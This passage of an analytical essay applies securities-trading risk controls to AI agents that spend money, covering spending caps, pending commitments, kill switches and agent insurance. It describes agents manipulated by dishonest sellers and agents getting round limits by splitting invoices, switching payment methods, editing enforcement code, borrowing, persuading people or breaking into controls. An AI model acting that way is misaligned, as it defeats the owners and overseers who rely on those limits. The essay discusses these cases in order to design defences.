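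The attacks manipulated the agent's judgment, which the signatures on an AP2 mandate do not protect. The results do not show that anyone can forge a mandate. But a manipulated agent can still present a valid mandate for the attacker's overpriced product, and every check will pass if the price is within the cap and the shop is allowed. A short list of approved shops would considerably reduce the opportunities for such an attack, and a user who approved the final purchase might notice the price.

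Microsoft researchers ran a larger test in 2025, a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace in which AI agents bought from other AI agents with play money. Some models resisted manipulation well, but with others, dishonest sellers redirected all of the payments to themselves. The test can't show how much money limits on a real wallet would have saved, but it suggests that owners need those limits more with some models than with others. Owners often switch models when a new one comes out, and a limit enforced outside the agent stays in place when they do.

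## Which trading controls carry over to AI agents and which do not

An owner who caps an agent's spending with software the agent cannot change is doing roughly what the SEC requires of brokers. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod uses Knight's failure to argue that people cannot approve every action of fast software, so they have to control the conditions under which it can act. But meelod also warns against copying trading controls lazily, because an agent has a much wider range of actions than a trading algorithm and works in less orderly surroundings.

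The calculations behind trading limits apply to AI agents almost unchanged. Most checks that need a market price do not carry over, and controls that rely on trained staff need someone else to perform them.

### A check outside the agent's reach

Citigroup's traders changed a limit without the required approval, and Goldman's staff repeatedly lifted a block that was working. The market access rule prevents customers from changing the checks by giving the broker exclusive control of them. An AI agent should be in the customer's position, able to request a payment but unable to change the limit or the program that enforces it.

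The SEC also barred brokers from using checks that the customer had written or maintained. That matters for AI agents because many write software. A coding agent that maintains a company's payment system also maintains the code that enforces its own spending limit, even if it has no permission to change the limit itself. The company could have people review every change to the payment system, or leave enforcement to its bank.

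The single checkpoint does not carry over to AI agents. An order can reach a US exchange only through a member, so a broker's check covers every order the customer sends through that broker. An agent may have a company card, a crypto wallet, a cloud account that bills monthly, and an e-mail address it can use to accept a supplier's quote. A $500 limit on the card does not limit the other three. The owner has to list every way the agent can commit money and remove the ones it doesn't need. Computer security experts call this least privilege. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend it for AI systems in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute (no connection with Knight Capital).

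The list tends to grow. meelod describes assistants that gradually gain powers as somebody adds a plugin, connects a database or automates the final click, none of which seems reckless at the time. It suggests deciding in advance what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may carry out with approval and what it may never do. A purchasing agent, for example, could compare suppliers but not sign a contract or release a payment.

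Brokers and payment companies also have different incentives. A broker has a reason to enforce a customer's limit because it pays if the customer can't. A payment company usually earns a fee on each payment that goes through, and may lose nothing if the customer authorised the purchase. It probably cares less than a broker about whether a limit is tight enough, so the agent's owner has to decide that.

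### Counting what the agent has promised to pay

An agent's spending limit should count pending commitments, just as a broker's exposure check counts open orders. An agent's commitments are more varied and include orders that a shop charges for when it ships them, scheduled transfers, unbilled usage of metered services, and subscriptions.

A broker can usually cancel an open order, but a subscription bought by an AI agent may bind the agent's owner for a year. If the agent signs a one-year software contract at $50 a month, a limit based on payments counts only $50 at first, although the owner owes $600. The limit should count the full $600 at signing, or at least the cost of ending the contract early.

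With metered services, nobody knows the price until the job is finished. The software can reserve the most the job could cost, such as $80 for a job that might cost between $5 and $80, and then release whatever the job doesn't use. This will sometimes block a job that would have stayed within the budget.

The SEC let brokers discount open orders because active traders cancel most of them. Most of an agent's purchases presumably go through, so there is little reason to discount them.

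### Refusals and what the agent does next

Hard blocks worked at Citigroup where warnings failed, and frequent requests for approval have the same weakness as warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person must approve every action, usually either the person approves without checking or the product loses out to a less safe competitor. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a person for all of an agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). It makes more sense to block spending above a limit automatically and ask a person only about the exceptions.

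A router has a few programmed responses when an exchange rejects its order, but an agent has some general ability to find another way to reach its goal. If a $50 cap blocks a $90 chair, the agent might ask the seller for two invoices of $45 or try a different means of payment. Traders also split orders to get around limits, and ESMA says that hard blocks should prevent this. For an agent, the software should count refused payments as well as successful ones, suspend the agent after perhaps three refusals in an hour, and add up payments to the same seller.

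A refusal can leave a task half done. Suppose an agent with a $500 limit books a non-refundable flight for $300 and then finds that the only hotel costs $250. The software refuses the hotel, and the owner has a flight she may not be able to use. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2018, when it resubmitted a purchase in time for the auction but not the linked sale. The software could avoid a half-booked trip by trying to reserve the full $550 before the first booking, and refusing the trip if that exceeds the limit.

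### Who can stop an agent

An automatic stop matters more than a manual one for an agent that works overnight, because often nobody will be watching it. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) opens with a portfolio that rebalances itself at 3:07 a.m., when no manager is awake. Even with staff at their desks, Knight took 45 minutes to stop its router. A named person still has to be able to stop harmful actions that no limit covers, and to decide whether the agent may start again.

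Closing the agent's program is not enough to stop its spending, because a payment scheduled for Friday may still go out if the agent stops on Wednesday. For a real shutdown, meelod says the owner needs to know things such as where the agent is running, which credentials it holds, what it has already changed, and which other systems somebody must freeze or reverse. The owner should also be able to revoke all of the agent's cards, tokens and wallet permissions without the agent's help.

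False alarms usually cost less with AI agents than in trading. Suppose a shopping agent has $400 left in its budget, and an unnecessary stop would cost its owner $10 in inconvenience. By the formula for stopping a trading system, she should stop the agent once she thinks the chance that it will waste the $400 has reached 10 / (10 + 400), or about 2.4%. The threshold would be higher for a business whose agents serve customers, because an unnecessary stop would cost it sales.

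Stopping one owner's agents does little if thousands of agents go wrong together, which could happen because many run on the same few models. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. This could happen even if every agent stayed within its own limit. In remarks quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

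Ordinary purchases don't pass through a common exchange, so it is less clear who would operate a kill switch for them. Card networks are the closest equivalent to an exchange. Visa requires agents to register, and could presumably block a faulty agent everywhere at once by refusing it payment tokens.

### Learning from near misses

After its accident in October 2011, Knight fixed the immediate cause but did not examine its controls on other systems. An owner who reviews an agent's blocked payments can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a decimal point and tries to pay $5,000 for a $50 item. A $50 cap blocks the payment, and the owner may conclude that the cap works. But the same error on a 45-cent item produces a $45 payment, which passes. To catch this, the owner can work out how much the same error would cost on a payment small enough to pass.

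Bad purchases within the budget never trigger a refusal. They show up as returns, refunds and complaints, so a review has to cover those as well as refusals. A bank has compliance staff to do this review and a regulator to enforce it, but a household has neither. The agent's developer and the payment company can see the same failure across many customers, so they can notice a pattern more easily.

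Reviews of agents also go out of date quickly. meelod points out that an agent's behaviour can change when a vendor updates the model or somebody adds a tool, so an approval given in March may not apply to the system running in June. Knight's failure began with a software update. An owner could treat each new model as a software update and, before the agent spends real money, test whether the limits still block oversized and repeated payments.

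### A worked budget for ten agents

Suppose a small business lets an agent spend up to $50 on each purchase and $500 a day. A fault makes the agent buy the same $50 item once a second. After ten seconds it has spent $500, and the software refuses the eleventh purchase. With only the $50 cap, the agent would spend $3,000 a minute, or $4.32 million in a day if the account held that much.

A daily cap that resets by itself allows the loss to happen again. With a $500 cap, a faulty agent spends $7,000 if the owner is away for two weeks, or $1,000 in 20 seconds if the fault starts ten seconds before midnight. The business can prevent both by suspending the agent when it reaches the cap and requiring a person to restart it. MIAX similarly requires brokers to ask for a higher threshold before they can resume trading.

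If the business runs ten such agents, each with its own $500 cap, and all of them develop the fault after the same update, together they spend $5,000 in the same ten seconds. A shared cap of $500 limits the total to $500, provided the software reserves each payment's amount against the cap before approving it.

However, one faulty agent can use up the whole $500 and leave the other nine with nothing. The business could instead combine a shared cap of $1,000 with a cap of $200 for each agent. One faulty agent would then stop after four purchases, leaving $800 for the rest, and all ten together could lose no more than $1,000.

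An approved-payee list doesn't lower the amount the agents can spend. It limits where the money can go, which affects how much of it comes back:

loss = amount spent × (1 − share recovered)

If the agents spend $500 at an office supplier that accepts returns for a 10% restocking fee, the business can return the goods and lose only $50. If they are tricked by a fraudulent web page into sending $500 in stablecoins to a stranger, the business probably loses all $500. A list of approved payees can exclude the stranger, but it offers less protection when an approved payee is a marketplace with thousands of sellers, because a dishonest seller can open a shop there.

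The last gap arises if the daily cap leaves out unshipped orders. Many shops charge the card only when they ship the goods, so one looping agent can place 3,600 orders in an hour, worth $180,000, before the first charge appears. Subscriptions cause a slower version of this problem. Ten one-year contracts at $50 a month use $500 of the daily cap on the first day but commit the business to $6,000.

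Suppose the business adds a cap of $1,000 on pending commitments, shared by all ten agents. The first contract leaves $550 still to pay. A second would raise the total to $1,100, so the software blocks it. The business has committed to $600 instead of $6,000.

The table adds these controls one at a time, using the simpler shared cap of $500. It assumes that all ten agents are faulty.

| Controls in place | Most the agents can commit in a day |
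|---|---|
| $50 per purchase | $43.2 million |
| Plus $500 a day for each agent | $5,000 in payments, and no limit on pending commitments |
| Plus a shared cap of $500 a day | $500 in payments, and no limit on pending commitments |
| Plus approved payees | The same amounts, but only to payees on the list |
| Plus a shared cap of $1,000 on pending commitments | $500 in payments and $1,000 pending |

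None of these controls depends on why the agents are buying, so they help against unforeseen faults but cannot distinguish good purchases from bad ones.

### Where buying differs from trading

A price band works because a share has a current market price, but many purchases have no equivalent. The price of a hotel room depends on the date, and a designer's quote for a new logo has no benchmark. Software can compare an offer with the owner's past purchases or with other sellers' prices, which works tolerably for printer paper but badly for anything unusual. A spending cap can also miss a high price. OpenAI's agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs with delivery, which a $50 cap would have allowed.

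Unwanted goods are also harder to sell than unwanted shares. Knight lost only about 7% of the value of its positions because it could sell them within a day. A business with 100 garden chairs it cannot return may recover very little. A broker can therefore set a customer's exposure limit far above the loss it would accept, but an owner willing to lose $500 on an agent's purchases should set the agent's spending limit at about $500.

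The limit is in one respect more reliable for purchases than for trading, because a short position can lose more than its notional value, while a buyer who pays $500 for something worthless loses only the $500.

This holds only if the agent pays with money the owner already has, because credit and contracts can commit the owner to more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but instead makes a leveraged bet, trading partly with borrowed money. If it borrows enough to control $100,000 of currency, a 10% fall wipes out the $10,000, and after a larger fall the owner may also owe money. A limit on payments would have counted only the $10,000. For agents that can borrow, the owner needs a limit on the size of the position, as in trading, or a ban on borrowing.

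Exchanges cancelled many of Goldman's mistaken trades, and card companies have procedures for disputed charges. Stablecoin transfers usually can't be cancelled or disputed in these ways, so an agent's limit on them should be lower than its limit on card payments.

An agent can also do serious harm without paying anybody. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a coding agent whose small error takes a service offline and a tax agent whose mistake leads to penalties far larger than its fee. meelod notes that a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, whereas the equivalent for an agent might be a limit on external messages, access to sensitive data or irreversible actions. The harm from a biased hiring decision or a misleading medical summary may have no price, so the software has no running total to check against a limit.

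### Agents that work around their limits

Knight's router repeated one faulty step and had no goal of buying shares, so a limit would have stopped it every time. An AI agent may try to work around a limit, perhaps without any bad intent, because doing so also helps it finish its task. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, concludes that risk managers should take a more adversarial approach because of the uncertainty in generative AI.

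The SEC barred customers from controlling the checks on their own orders because it assumed that they would prefer looser limits and might know of weaknesses in software they had written. It did not assume this about a broker's own programs, and relied on annual reviews and the chief executive's signature instead. It would be safer for a company to treat its AI agent like a customer with market access, whose orders the broker checks however well it knows the customer. The company may be inclined to treat the agent like one of its own programs because it set the agent up.

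Hedge funds do not normally break into their broker's computers to raise a limit, and if one did, the law would punish the people responsible. Nothing comparable deters an AI agent. The check therefore has to withstand anything the agent is technically able to do, and the owner needs to reconsider it when a more capable model arrives. Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and may have been growing even faster by 2026.

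### Compensation when prevention fails

A limit caps how much an agent can lose but doesn't determine who bears the loss. When a customer can't fully pay for its trades, the broker pays the rest. Most agents have no such arrangement, and Breeden listed liability for erroneous or fraudulent payments among the biggest open issues.

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues proposed in April 2026, would let users buy protection in advance. A third party would hold the agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the work. If the agent also has to handle the user's money, an underwriter can insure that money for a premium. The underwriter may require the company providing the agent to put up collateral, which the company forfeits if the agent fails in a way the policy covers.

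In the paper's example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the agent loses the whole $10 and the policy covers it in full, the provider forfeits the $1 collateral, the underwriter pays the other $9, and the user gets her $2 fee back, so she loses only the $0.20 premium.

The paper's pricing formula comes to

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

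where p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, M is the money at risk, D is the collateral, and λ is a margin for costs and profit. With $9 at risk after collateral and no margin, a premium of $0.20 is fair if the agent fails about once in 45 attempts. At a failure rate of 15%, it would have to be $1.35.

If the user employs an assistant to deal with the provider, the assistant cannot release her money unless she or the underwriter also approves. The underwriter is in much the same position as a broker under the market access rule, because it pays for failures and can refuse to release the money. If the user declines the insurance or the provider refuses to post collateral, the user must sign a statement accepting the whole risk before the job can continue.

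Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. They chose the numbers to explore the mechanism and did not base them on real agents. When the underwriter knew the risks exactly and charged no margin, users bought cover for 45% of transactions and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. Doubling the premiums (λ = 1) kept it solvent, but users then bought cover for only 13% of transactions and their losses fell by 24%.

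These figures overstate the scheme's benefit to users because the simulation leaves premiums out of their losses. A fair premium equals the underwriter's expected payout, so much of the reduction comes from replacing occasional large losses with regular small premiums. That is useful, as any insurance is, but it does not make users 61% better off. The part of the reduction that providers' collateral covers is a real gain for users.

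The results also depend on how well the underwriter estimates risk. When it missed all of the risk, it set premiums so low that users bought cover for 82% of transactions, and it lost about 48 times as much as with accurate estimates. The paper identifies risk estimation as the main obstacle. Insurers need a record of past failures, and an agent's record becomes less useful whenever the underlying model changes.

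The simulation also treats failures as independent. If one faulty update made thousands of agents fail on the same day, the claims would all arrive together. Yadav (2020) argues that trading firms can easily create risks far larger than they can provide for in advance or pay for afterwards. Knight survived only because other firms rescued it.

Compensation therefore works best on top of a hard limit, because the underwriter then knows the most it could owe. The Agentic Risk Standard could work alongside existing payment methods. AP2 or Mastercard's Verifiable Intent would establish whether a payment is within what the user authorised, and the standard would settle who pays if it goes wrong. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a separate clearing layer that would issue the instructions to release, refund or forfeit the money under standards of this kind.

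### Whether ordinary controls are enough

The case for borrowing controls from trading is part of a wider argument made by Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but propose to prevent harm by limiting AI systems' power, meaning their ability to change their surroundings. Their methods include circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, fail-safes, monitoring, and designs that make actions reversible. All of these come from established fields of engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor see only a very limited role for training AI systems to have good aims or for having people approve every decision.

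They expect businesses to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using, and they want regulation to cover cases where self-interest is not enough. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo has been cautious and has done better commercially than its less careful rivals, Cruise and Uber. They acknowledge that they could be too optimistic if competition rewards carelessness, or if a company is so large that its accidents do great damage before it goes out of business. They also say that AI is much easier to control if it does not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI.

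The evidence from trading partly supports this. Markets did punish Knight, and a simple limit on total exposure would have contained a failure that nobody foresaw. But Knight did not build that limit, despite its self-interest and the market access rule, and Merrill lowered its limits only after the SEC began investigating.

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay mainly about the deliberate misuse of AI. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI models, but they concede a related weakness, that the US government's record on such work is underwhelming.

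Critics object that such controls tend to arrive after the losses, which is only partly true in trading. The SEC proposed the market access rule before the crash of May 2010 and adopted it well before Knight failed. The European guidance on pre-trade checks did come after a crash. ESMA published it in 2026, following a 2024 review prompted by the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which Citigroup's mistaken basket of trades had set off. A four-year delay would be long for AI, given how quickly the field changes. In Dempster (2026), *AI's Next Flash Crash?*, a director at the broker TradeStation urges brokers to change their controls before the market forces them to.

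Trading controls also depend on every order passing through a regulated firm. An agent's orders do so when it trades through a broker, as on the Agentic Trading platform that Robinhood had launched by July 2026, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). But there is no such firm when someone types their card number into an agent's chat window. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

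Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said the risk of rogue agents would help keep them in work for a while, but individual investors can already let an agent trade for them. The Bank of England had long insisted that its existing rules could cope with AI, but Breeden, speaking for the Bank, now says they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

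The deepest disagreement is about AI systems that work against their limits. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project rejects the view that control is enough without alignment, which means AI systems having the aims their developers intended. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs, although its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

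This disagreement matters little for small budgets. An agent with a prepaid balance of $500 can spend at most $500, whether it is confused, manipulated or hostile, provided it has no other source of money and cannot tamper with the account. Critics object that a highly capable agent might get around those conditions by earning or borrowing money elsewhere, persuading someone to raise the limit, or breaking into the system that enforces it. Trading offers almost no evidence about such agents, because the programs that caused its worst accidents did none of these things.
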